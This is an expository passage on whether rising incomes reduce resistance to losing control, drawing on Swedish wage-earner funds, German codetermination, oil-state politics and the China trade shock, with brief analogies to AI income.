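### Swedish unions ask for ownership

Swedish unions went much further than the UAW, and their wage policy was part of the reason. From the 1950s they bargained nationally for similar pay rises everywhere. Weak companies that could not afford them closed or shrank, and the state helped their workers move to better jobs. Highly profitable companies could have paid more, and union economists worried that the workers' restraint was making those companies' owners richer.

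In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, chief economist of the main union confederation, proposed a remedy, which the confederation endorsed the next year. Every company with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 10 to 20 per cent of its profits each year to union-controlled "wage-earner funds" (Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). The company would keep the cash, but its existing owners would hold a shrinking share of the company.

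Suppose a company's yearly profit is 10 per cent of its value, and each year it must issue the funds new shares worth a fifth of that profit. The number of shares then grows by 2 per cent a year. After t years the old owners hold 1/1.02ᵗ of the company, which falls below half after 35 years. With a profit of 15 per cent, this takes 24 years. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a similar range of 20 to 35 years.

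Meidner said openly that the purpose was to "deprive the old capital owners of their power". He said experience had shown that influence without ownership was not enough. Decades of rising wages had not made the Swedish unions lose interest in control. Higher wages may even have encouraged the demand for it, since workers with secure jobs and decent pay were freer to think about who owned the factory.

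It is less clear that ordinary Swedes wanted the funds. The idea was popular with Social Democratic activists, who sang the "Internationale" when the party congress approved a version in 1981. Among the public, 27 per cent favoured the funds that September and 38 per cent opposed them. After a year of campaigning by business, 15 per cent were in favour and 57 per cent opposed. Voters returned the Social Democrats to power in 1982 anyway, but ranked the funds only sixth among the issues that mattered to them.

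The biggest protest was against the funds. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched through Stockholm in a demonstration that employers had organised. Profits were rising because of a 16 per cent devaluation of the currency, and the government insisted that the funds would supply business with capital. Many owners still saw the funds as a threat to their existence. This is one of the few cases in which a well-off group faced a loss of control while its income was rising, and the group resisted fiercely. However, the owners would also have paid a new tax on profits, so they were defending their money as well as their control.

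By then the party had removed most of what they feared. Under the law passed in late 1983, five regional funds used tax money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, and new money would stop in 1990. By the end of 1991 the funds together owned 2.6 per cent of the Stockholm stock market. *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) found that they had generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over companies. Its figures run to 1989, before share prices fell. The funds' shares could earn money but hardly ever decide a vote, and this difference between income and control also matters for proposals to give the public stakes in AI companies.

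A centre-right government abolished the funds as soon as it took office in 1991. It divided the money between research foundations and venture capital companies, partly so that no later government could put the funds back together. This made a revival very expensive, so the government did not have to rely on its opponents' promises about the future. One of the venture capital companies, Bure, went on to invest heavily in private schools and hospitals.

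Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Westerberg stresses the hostility of business and the caution of the party's leaders, who kept weakening the proposal to make it acceptable. New Politics blames the unions' centralisation. Meidner's plan would have given control largely to union officials, and critics at the time asked what an ordinary employee would gain from that. A well-paid worker might reasonably have seen little difference between control by an owner and control by a union board, since both were distant.

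### Board seats in Germany

West Germany gave workers a formal say in their companies without giving them ownership, a system called codetermination. German companies have a supervisory board that appoints the managers and oversees major decisions. In 1951, after unions threatened to strike, parliament gave workers in coal and steel half of the seats on these boards. A 1952 law gave workers in many other companies a third. In 1976 parliament raised this to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but it gave the chair a tie-breaking vote, and the shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree.

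Workers thus got the information that GM had refused to Reuther, and a hearing before major decisions, but outside coal and steel the owners could still outvote them. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested the effect of the one-third rule by comparing smaller stock companies founded after August 1994, which a reform had exempted, with slightly older ones, which had to keep it. They found no difference in wages or in labour's share of income. Opponents of codetermination had feared that it would drive investment away, but the companies with worker representatives invested, if anything, a little more. These findings cover only a minority of seats, so they do not show what the majority Meidner wanted would do.

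### When progress turns into anger

Workers at GM, in Luton and in Sweden all grew richer for years but made their boldest demands at different times. Theorists in this period proposed two explanations for when a prosperous population turns against those in charge.

James Davies set out the J-curve in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962), named for the upside-down J that living standards form on a chart. When living standards rise for a long time, people come to expect further improvement. If conditions then suddenly worsen, expectations keep rising for a while, and the gap between what people expect and what they get becomes intolerable. Davies applied this to the Rhode Island rebellion of 1842, the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

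Hirschman's tunnel effect, illustrated earlier by the traffic jam, can lead to unrest without a downturn, because people lose patience if others keep moving ahead and they do not. Davies's theory implies that a government that wants to avoid unrest should prevent sudden falls in income, while Hirschman's implies that steady growth may also be dangerous if the same people always benefit.

Ravallion and Lokshin (2000), in *Who wants to redistribute?*, tested part of the tunnel effect with a representative survey of Russian adults in 1996. If hope makes people tolerate inequality, poor people who expect to rise should be less keen on redistribution, and well-off people who expect to fall should be keener. They found this pattern. Poorer Russians generally favoured redistribution more than richer ones, but people who expected their living standards to fall also supported it more strongly, and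 this effect was greatest among the well-off. Few Russians expected to do better, which helps explain the strong overall demand for redistribution that the survey found.

The survey supports the idea that expectations matter independently of current income. But respondents described their own prospects, whereas in the tunnel analogy people gain hope from seeing others move. Each person was also surveyed only once, so the results could not show hope turning into anger. And favouring redistribution in a survey is much easier than striking or voting to take power from someone.

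A more general objection is that both theories are easy to fit to events afterwards. The GM strike of 1970 fits both. Pay had risen for twenty years and then fallen behind prices, as in the J-curve. GM had remained very profitable while workers waited for a share of the profits, as in the tunnel. If there had been no strike, a defender of either theory could have said that the fall in pay was too small or that workers were still hopeful. Neither theory has a threshold for how long the good years must last or how far expectations must exceed reality, and historians usually have no direct measure of what people expected.

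Davies also chose cases in which a revolt had happened. A fair test would include all the downturns after long booms that did not lead to revolt. David Snyder and Charles Tilly tried something closer to this in *Hardship and Collective Violence in France* (1972), using yearly records from 1830 to 1960, including quiet years. They compared the scale of violent protest with measures of hardship based on prices and production, and found no reliable link. Protest was more closely related to government repression and struggles for national power than to living standards.

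## Oil wealth and the demand for a say in government, 1970 to today

The governments that faced strikers in Detroit and socialists in Berlin relied largely on taxes from a working population. A government that owns large oilfields can tax its people lightly and still give them free schools, cheap petrol and public jobs. Its citizens may grow richer while the government depends less on them. Political scientists have argued for half a century about whether oil money makes citizens less likely to demand a say in government.

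### The rentier state

Economists use "rent" to mean the income from a scarce resource above what is needed to keep the resource in production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents from abroad and little from taxing its own people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern use of the term "rentier state" to Hussein Mahdavy, who applied it to Iran in 1970. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states that receive the rent directly and where only a few people are involved in earning it, while the rest distribute or spend it. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi that year, linked low taxes to weak demands for representation.

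The argument draws on European history, where English and French kings had to bargain with their subjects over taxes. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, doubted that it applied to that region. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but he saw little evidence that taxes had led people to demand democracy. Field experiments have since tested the link between taxes and political demands more directly.

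Iran itself soon became an awkward case. Its oil income multiplied in the 1970s, yet by the end of the decade a revolution had overthrown the shah. Although a rentier state may need few of its people, it depends heavily on those few. Iran's oil workers were a small part of the population, but they could withhold almost all the income the state depended on, and their strikes in late 1978 cut off most of the country's oil exports.

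### Five ways oil could protect a ruler

Ross separated five mechanisms that earlier writers had often treated as one. Only government spending and low taxes make people less inclined to resist, while the others mainly take away their means of resisting.

| Mechanism | How it could protect the ruler | What it weakens | Change in oil's estimated effect when Ross allowed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | People who pay little have less reason to ask where the money goes | The will to resist | 17 per cent smaller |
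| Spending | Jobs, services and favours leave fewer people aggrieved | The will to resist | 7 per cent smaller |
| No independent groups | The state closes or displaces the businesses and associations that could organise people | The means | None |
| Repression | Oil pays for soldiers and police | The means | 6 per cent smaller |
| Missing social change | Few people move into the skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power | Mostly the means | Unclear |

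The last column comes from a statistical study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of economic output. The basic equation was:

democracy score = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(other minerals) + b₃(log of income) + b₄(Muslim share of population) + b₅(membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries) + b₆(earlier democracy score) + an adjustment for each year

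Ross measured every term on the right of the equation, except the year adjustment, five years before the score on the left. The estimate for b₁ was −0.035, so each extra percentage point of output from fuel exports went with a score 0.035 points lower. For a country where fuel exports made up around 45 per cent of output, as in Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, this amounts to about 1.5 points.

The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points over five years if income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products had no such harmful effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually brings the state little rent.

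Ross then added a measure of each mechanism to the equation to see whether oil's own effect shrank. Even if the reductions in the table could be added together, about 70 per cent of the link between oil and autocracy would remain unexplained. The measures were also crude; for example, Ross had no count of independent associations and used the size of the government instead. Ross still found no consensus on the mechanisms in a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013).

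A democracy score also describes a country's institutions and does not count protests, so it cannot separate contented people from defeated ones.

### Why the choice of comparison changes the answer

Ross's main results relied heavily on differences between countries. According to a footnote, oil was no longer statistically significant when each country was compared only with itself over time. The link between income and democracy had disappeared in the same kind of test.

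Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that the right comparison was over time. Earlier researchers had in effect assumed that Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had not found oil. Haber and Menaldo thought Colombia was a more sensible comparison. The two were a single country at independence from Spain, and both were poor, racially divided and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. Colombia never depended on oil nearly as much, yet dictators fell in Colombia in 1957 and in Venezuela in 1958, and elected civilians then governed both countries for decades.

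In a 2011 article, Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800. Greater reliance was associated with less democracy in 8 countries and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries could show little about oil's effect on politics. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, and in 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies also kept most of the rents from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. If oil protects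 rulers by giving them money, it could not have done much for most of them before then.

Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers.

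They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had tracked oil countries over time without comparing them with a control group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oil country's score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 over thirty years, while the score of a similar country without oil rises from 25 to 60. Oil looks harmless or even helpful if we look only at the oil country's 10-point gain. But the other country gained 35 points, so the oil country might have gained 25 more without oil.

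The answer then depends on which countries belong in the control group. If the oil country's neighbours have no oil and also stayed near 30, oil no longer seems to matter. This problem arises in the Middle East, where countries without oil have also had low democracy scores. When Ross allowed for whatever else the states of the Arabian Peninsula have in common, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent. Haber and Menaldo had at least considered the need for a control group, since their 2008 draft proposed comparing each country with the trend in its region.

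Andersen and Ross's estimates also vary with the year in which they assume the change took place. A rise in oil income of $2,618 per person (one standard deviation) lowered the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they assumed the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed 1984. They think nationalisation helped oil-rich autocrats withstand the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but accept that they cannot prove it without better data.

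Later studies have not settled the matter. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, followed 61 oil-producing countries from 1974 to 2008 and found no robust long-run effect on democracy, civil liberties or political rights, even after 1980. They estimated how each country responded to changes in its own oil rents, so their analysis of democracy scores had to exclude nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil works by preventing change, its effect may have been strongest in the excluded countries.

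Lall addressed a different weakness, the many gaps in the data, by filling them with several sets of plausible values, a method called multiple imputation. The results supported Andersen and Ross's finding of a harmful effect after the nationalisations. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* describes a further objection, based on the history of the Arabian Peninsula, that researchers can study only the states that survived. If small monarchies with oil stayed independent while larger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies without it, the surviving states would show a link between oil and monarchy even if oil had never changed how anyone was governed.

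Ahmadov's meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative overall effect on democracy. Blanco and colleagues describe the effect as small, and note that it was more negative in the Middle East and North Africa but positive in Latin America. The evidence that oil harms democracy everywhere is therefore weak. More likely, oil has helped some autocracies last since about 1980, though how much is uncertain.

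### Oil and the government already in place

Averages across all countries may hide a difference between autocracies and democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark estimated how a country's dependence on oil and other minerals in one year affected its chance of being a democracy the next. They did this separately for autocracies and democracies, using data on 166 countries going back to 1816.

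In autocracies, more dependence made democracy less likely. For a country with about Egypt's dependence and a 5 per cent chance of being a democracy the following year, doubling that dependence would reduce the chance to 3.8 per cent. A lasting rise has a larger effect because it builds up over the years. In a country like Saudi Arabia, a permanent rise of one-tenth would more than halve the chance of democracy ten years later. The study found no appreciable effect on the survival of existing democracies.

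Wiens and colleagues could not strictly compare each country with itself, because that would have excluded the 58 countries that were autocracies throughout and the 25 that were democracies throughout, half of their sample of 166. Their method keeps these countries but relies on the stronger assumption that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to how much oil they have.

Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, argued that oil revenue is one of several kinds of money that governments can spend without taxing anyone. Others are foreign aid, borrowing and profits from state companies. Together these sources covered an average of 27 per cent of government spending in Morrison's data for 1973 to 2001. Each was associated with fewer regime changes in both dictatorships and democracies.

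Morrison built on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In a dictatorship, poorer citizens are the danger to the government, and non-tax revenue pays for services that may placate them. In a democracy, the danger comes from the rich, who may support a coup to escape high taxes. Non-tax revenue lets voters have public services without taxing the rich so heavily. Morrison found both patterns, with more social spending in dictatorships that had such revenue and lower taxes on elites in democracies that had it. If this is right, a material gain can also protect democracy by weakening resistance from people who might overthrow it.

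Morrison disagrees with Wiens and colleagues about democracies partly because they counted different events. Morrison counted any large move up or down the democracy scale, including moves from one kind of autocracy to another. Wiens and colleagues counted only changes between autocracy and democracy. Both found that the money helps existing autocracies last.

Rulers can achieve the same result with weapons. In a mathematical model by Brausmann and Grieg (2023), a ruler and an opposition both buy arms, and the opposition chooses when to attack. An oil discovery delays the attack and makes it less likely to succeed, even if nobody becomes more content. In their data, giant discoveries reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent.

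University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* reports a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries between 1950 and 2010. Oil discoveries made leaders more secure in office only in countries with weaker democratic institutions, where voters are less able to remove a leader peacefully. Discoveries of other minerals made leaders more secure everywhere.

### Payment and force in the Gulf in 2011

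When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, several oil-rich governments quickly offered their people money. According to Oil Change International's *Oil and Democracy Don't Mix*, Saudi Arabia offered $130 billion, partly for higher wages and unemployment benefits, and Kuwait offered each citizen 1,000 dinars in cash, along with free food. The campaign group calls such payments bribes. They also fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which rulers pay when they feel threatened.

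Saudi Arabia had few large protests outside its mainly Shia Eastern Province. But the government had also banned demonstrations and filled the streets with police on the day activists had chosen for a national protest. Its spending plans included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Because the programme gave some Saudis an income while also strengthening the state's ability to stop protests, we cannot tell from the relative calm how much the payments reduced unrest.

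The king of Bahrain also promised 1,000 dinars, to every family, three days before protests planned for 14 February. The protests went ahead, and crowds occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital and demanded an elected government. Some later called for an end to the monarchy. The police cleared the roundabout with deadly force, but protesters soon returned. In March troops from Saudi Arabia and police from the United Arab Emirates entered the country, the king declared a state of emergency, and security forces cleared the roundabout again. An independent commission later counted 35 deaths linked to the unrest, five of them from torture. Employers dismissed thousands of workers after the strikes and protests.

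According to Morrison, non-tax revenue covered an average of 77 per cent of Bahrain's government spending between 1973 and 2001. Few states fit the rentier description better, yet a large part of the population rebelled. Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a Shia majority that has long complained of discrimination in jobs and politics. A payment to every family did nothing to address these complaints. Bahrain also had less oil money per person than Kuwait or Qatar, so a defender of the theory could say the payment was too small.

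This defence works less well for Kuwait, where the payments were generous. In November 2011, ten months after the emir announced the payments, protesters stormed parliament during a campaign against corruption, and the prime minister resigned later that month. In October 2012 tens of thousands marched against the emir's changes to the electoral law. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament and more freedom to organise than their neighbours, so their resistance after the payments suggests that some of the calm elsewhere in the Gulf came from fear.

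### When the money runs short

If payments only delay resistance, it should return when governments cut them. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Algeria's government cut imports and spending. In October 1988 young people rioted in Algiers and other cities, and the army killed hundreds. The next year a new constitution allowed rival parties. In January 1992 the army cancelled a national election that an Islamist party was about to win, and a civil war followed.

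Jordan had little oil but depended on aid and money its citizens sent home from the Gulf. Ross cites work by Laurie Brand, who linked a fall in this income in the 1980s to greater pressure for representation. After price rises set off riots in April 1989, King Hussein held the first general election in more than twenty years. The king kept most of his power, but Jordanians gained an elected parliament.

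The same thing did not happen in Saudi Arabia. After another fall in oil prices, the government cut allowances for public employees in September 2016. It restored them in April 2017, around the time activists were calling for protests online. In 2020 it ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled value-added tax to 15 per cent, and no mass protests followed. By then the government had imprisoned clerics, activists and members of the royal family. It had also allowed cinemas and let women drive, which may have won support among young people.

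A longer-term comparison points to the same pattern as in Algeria and Jordan. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) compares countries' politics before and after peak oil output and finds the relationship described in its title. But a more democratic government does not prove that people resisted more. The state may have had less money for police, or may have needed taxes again and made concessions to get them.

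### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Fuel exports made up 13 per cent of Norway's economic output in 1995, more than twice the share in Indonesia. But Norway had held elections for over a century before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Wiens and colleagues cite Norway as a country where people could already monitor the government when the oil revenue began.

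Norway's parliament set up an oil fund in 1990. The state puts its oil income into the fund, which invests it abroad and was worth about $2 trillion by the end of 2025. Under a political agreement, the government normally spends only the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year. This money goes into the ordinary budget, which parliament debates and votes on. Norwegians receive no cheques from the fund and still pay high taxes, so they have the same reasons as other taxpayers to watch what the government does.

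Alaska chose to pay people directly. Its voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, hoped dividend recipients would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. The state had also abolished its income tax in 1980, two years before the first dividend.

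Alaskans did defend the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and more than 80 per cent said no. When oil income fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. Opponents sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the money each year and that the governor could veto it. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising a full dividend. Legislators still argue over whether to spend the money on dividends or on schools and other services. The 2025 payment was $1,000.

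The dividend therefore gave Alaskans something specific to defend rather than making them passive, and because they could vote, cutting it was risky for politicians. But they were mostly defending a payment, which gives nobody a say in where companies drill or how the fund invests. Disputes over its size can also draw attention away from these decisions. Dividends for people who live near data centres could have the same effect.

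Sudden oil wealth does not always explain a country's political trouble. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and its economy has grown extremely fast since. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude from interviews and data that oil did not cause the recent weakening of Guyana's democracy. They blame winner-take-all elections, deep ethnic divisions, and parties with limited commitment to democratic rules, all of which predate oil production.

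### People who had power to lose

Most citizens of the Gulf monarchies have never been able to choose their government. If they stay quiet, oil money may be reducing their demand for that power. Giving up a power already in use is different, because people who have voted for decades have parties, newspapers and habits of protest, and they know what they are losing. Wiens and colleagues stress that their findings are about how autocracies last, not how they begin.

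A few groups in oil states did lose influence as the money arrived. Before Kuwait exported oil, its rulers depended on merchants for customs duties and loans. In 1938 leading merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Once oil income began in 1946, the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' money. It gave them contracts, bought their land at high prices and protected their businesses, and they largely withdrew from politics. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. The merchants grew richer and mostly accepted their loss of control. But they had also lost the leverage they had used in 1938, so they may have accepted it partly because they saw they could no longer win.

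Venezuela is the closest example involving a whole electorate. It had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Workers at the state oil company joined a general strike against Chávez in December 2002 and cut off most exports. The strike failed after two months, and the government dismissed about 18,000 of the oil workers. Oil prices then rose for years, and the government spent heavily on clinics, food and other services. Poverty fell sharply, and Chávez won the 2006 election with 63 per cent of the vote. During the same years, the government filled the supreme court with allies and tightened its hold on the state oil company and broadcasting.

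When oil prices fell after 2014, Venezuela's economy collapsed, and in December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The supreme court then blocked most of what the new parliament tried to do. More than a hundred people died during mass protests in 2017, but the government stayed in power. The oil money had not made everyone content, since many Venezuelans had resisted from the beginning. But others turned against the government only when the money ran out, and by then the courts and the state oil company were no longer independent of it.

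Venezuela is a single case, and Chávez's supporters had reasons other than money, including anger at the parties that had governed before. Most other democracies with oil have remained democratic. Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" expect AI income to free governments from their dependence on workers and taxpayers, as oil has done in some countries. Norwegian voters have kept their say over the oil money, but their government still depends on them, because most work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages.

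## Political responses to cheap imports and lost jobs

People in oil states can usually tell which government is giving them money, but consumers in rich countries gained through lower prices, not payments, when Chinese factories began selling them huge quantities of clothes, furniture and televisions. Some also lost their jobs because their employers could not compete. A rapid rise in imports that hits some industries and places much harder than others is a trade shock, and economists call this one the China shock. It offers a rough test of whether a material gain prevents resistance, because nearly everyone could buy the cheaper goods while only some towns lost their factories.

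### Who gained and who lost

Between 2000 and 2007, trade with China made the average American household about $1,500 a year better off, according to Sager and Jaravel (2019) in *The price effects of trade*. Using official price records for hundreds of thousands of products, they found that prices in a category fell by about 2 per cent for each percentage point of the market that Chinese goods gained. In proportion to income, low-income groups gained about 15 per cent more than average. Over half of the total gain came from goods made in the United States, mainly because American producers cut their profit margins to keep their customers. Shoppers who paid less for these American goods were unlikely to connect the saving with China.

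Other evidence suggests that poorer consumers gain more from trade. *Measuring the Unequal Gains from Trade* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2014) uses a model of many countries to estimate how much real income people would lose if their country stopped all trade. On average, someone at the 10th percentile of income would lose 63 per cent, and someone at the 90th percentile 28 per cent. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on services, which countries trade relatively little. These figures cover all trade, not just trade with China, and they leave out any effect on wages.

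American manufacturing employment fell by 19 per cent between October 2000 and March 2007. Imports caused only part of this fall. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three other economists estimated in 2016 that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

Sager and Jaravel put the consumer gain at $411,464 for each displaced job, when such jobs paid about $40,000 a year. *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (Jaravel and Sager 2020) gives a range of $288,147 to $477,555, depending on the method. But an earlier draft, which the Cato Institute cites, gave only $101,250 per lost manufacturing job. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of lost jobs. The draft's total gain of $202 billion implies about two million. A gain of $1,500 for each of roughly 115 million households comes to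 $172 billion, which at $411,464 per job implies only about 420,000. The table shows how much the number of jobs affects the estimate.

| | 420,000 jobs lost | 2 million jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer gain per lost job | $411,000 | $86,000 |
| Total lost pay, at $40,000 a job | $17 billion | $80 billion |
| Cost per household of replacing all of it | About $150 | About $700 |
| What remains of each household's $1,500 | About $1,350 | About $800 |

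On either count, consumers could have replaced all the lost pay and still had money left over. In practice, programmes such as Trade Adjustment Assistance replaced only a small part of it. A worker who lost a $40,000-a-year job and saved $1,500 a year on shopping was $38,500 a year worse off until they found other work.

These workers therefore lost income as well as whatever leverage their jobs had given them, so their reaction does not show how people respond to losing control while growing richer. A comparison of American towns, like Kersting's comparison of German constituencies, would also miss any effect that was the same everywhere. The studies can show that low prices did not prevent a political reaction where jobs disappeared, but not whether low prices prevented one elsewhere. Majority opinion in the United States did not turn against globalisation in these years, but that may be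 because most people had not lost a job to it.

### Measuring the shock town by town

The best-known study of the political effects is Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?* It covers American elections from 2000 to 2016, a period in which China's share of world manufacturing exports tripled, from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010. The method has five steps:

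1. Divide the mainland United States into commuting zones, groups of neighbouring counties that form a local labour market.
2. For each manufacturing industry, measure how much imports from China grew compared with the initial size of the American market.
3. Average these figures for each zone, weighting each industry by its share of local jobs in 2000.
4. Predict each zone's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries.
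5. Match the zones to congressional districts, and test whether politics changed more where exposure was higher.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to this:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the US market)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two towns each have 20 per cent of their workers in factories. One makes furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 10 per cent of the American furniture market, so the town's exposure is 2 points. The other processes food, where the growth in Chinese imports equals 0.5 per cent of the market, so its exposure is 0.1 points. Autor and colleagues controlled for each zone's total manufacturing share, so they were mostly comparing towns like these rather than a factory town with a university town.

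The instrument in step 4 is the growth in Chinese sales to other rich countries. American imports of a product may rise because Americans want more of it, which would also create jobs at American factories, so a simple comparison could make imports look less harmful than they were. But if Chinese sales of the same product also surged in Germany, Japan and Australia, the likelier cause is that Chinese factories had become more productive. The estimate could still be wrong if something else, such as automation, was affecting the same industries in every rich country. Autor and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for the share of local work that was routine.

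### Fewer moderates and more Republicans

Autor and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of import exposure than in one at the 25th. Conservative Republicans made the gains, and by 2016 their chance of winning had risen by 13.2 points more in the more exposed district. Moderate Democrats suffered most of the losses.

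The Republicans' share of the vote did not rise in the same way. The estimates suggest that they gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats gained in districts already safe for one party. Turnout rose 2.6 points more in the more exposed district. This fits the finding described earlier that American voters stayed home where robots had spread but not where imports had.

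Import competition helped conservative Republicans where most residents were non-Hispanic whites. Elsewhere, liberal Democrats' chance of winning had risen 21.5 percentage points by 2016, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Political donations also moved away from the centre. By 2010, donations from left-wing donors had grown about 35 per cent more in the more exposed district than in the less exposed one, and those from right-wing donors about 23 per cent more, with no clear change among moderates.

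Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose about 0.9 percentage points more in a county with high exposure to imports than in one with low exposure. Between 2000 and 2016, the difference was about 1 point. These differences are small compared with the swings in many counties, but the 2016 election was extremely close. Autor and colleagues calculated that if the import shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and therefore the presidency. The calculation assumes that imports affected the election only through local vote shares.

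"Importing Political Polarization?" describes its evidence as "strong though not definitive". Many of its estimates, including those for conservative Republicans and presidential elections, are imprecise, and if imports had no effect, chance alone would produce estimates this large 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Splitting districts by race also increases the risk of a false finding. American politics had been growing more polarised since the late 1970s, so the China shock cannot have started the trend.

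### Voters who first turned to the Democrats

The Republican gains in Congress did not appear until 2010, although most of the growth in imports had come by 2008. This could be a delayed reaction, but a study that begins earlier found a different pattern. *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2015) compared elections after 2000 with those of the 1990s.

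Since 1980, American presidents had let Chinese goods in at low tariffs one year at a time. If Congress had refused to renew the low tariffs, the average tariff would have risen from about 4 per cent to 34 per cent, and this risk discouraged companies from investing in trade with China. In October 2000 Congress made the low tariffs permanent. The change mattered most in industries where the threatened tariff had been highest, so Che and colleagues compared counties by how many of their jobs were in those industries.

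In the following decade, the more exposed counties moved towards the Democrats. The Democratic share of votes for the House of Representatives rose by 2.2 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The shift was weaker in Senate elections, and exposure had no clear effect on presidential votes or turnout. By 2016 the Democratic advantage had disappeared.

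Che and colleagues think voters backed whichever party was more likely to restrict trade. To test this, they compared representatives who had narrowly won, since districts where a Democrat barely won should closely resemble those where a Republican did. In the early 2000s, these Democrats voted against trade significantly more often than the Republicans. From 2012 to 2016, the Republicans were about as hostile to trade as the Democrats, or more so. By then the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed many trade agreements, had gained influence among Republicans, and it had more activists in areas exposed to import competition.

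On this account, voters switched parties but still wanted to slow the imports, which counts as resistance in the strict sense. The result is consistent with the later Republican gains because Autor and colleagues began their study of Congress in 2002, after part of the shift to the Democrats had happened.

Districts exposed to cheap imports also got some of what they wanted, though not enough to stop the imports. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that representatives of these districts in both parties became more likely to vote for protectionist bills, and that the effect was about twice as large in competitive seats.

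### NAFTA and the vote for Brexit

An earlier trade deal, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), led voters to break with one party faster and more clearly. It removed most tariffs between the United States and Mexico from January 1994. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2022) compares counties by how much tariffs had protected them from Mexican competition in 1990. By 2000, the most exposed quarter of counties had lost roughly 5 to 8 per cent of their jobs relative to the least exposed quarter. People did not move away in noticeable numbers, and government benefits offset only a modest part of the loss.

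These counties, many of them in the upper South, had been the most Democratic in the country. By the early 2000s they voted Republican at least as heavily as any other group. Choi and colleagues also used a survey that questioned the same people in 1992 and 1994. Many of those who favoured limits on imports in 1992 had moved towards the Republicans by 1994. The shift came too early for most of them to have lost a job because of NAFTA, so it looks more like a reaction to the policy than to a fall in income.

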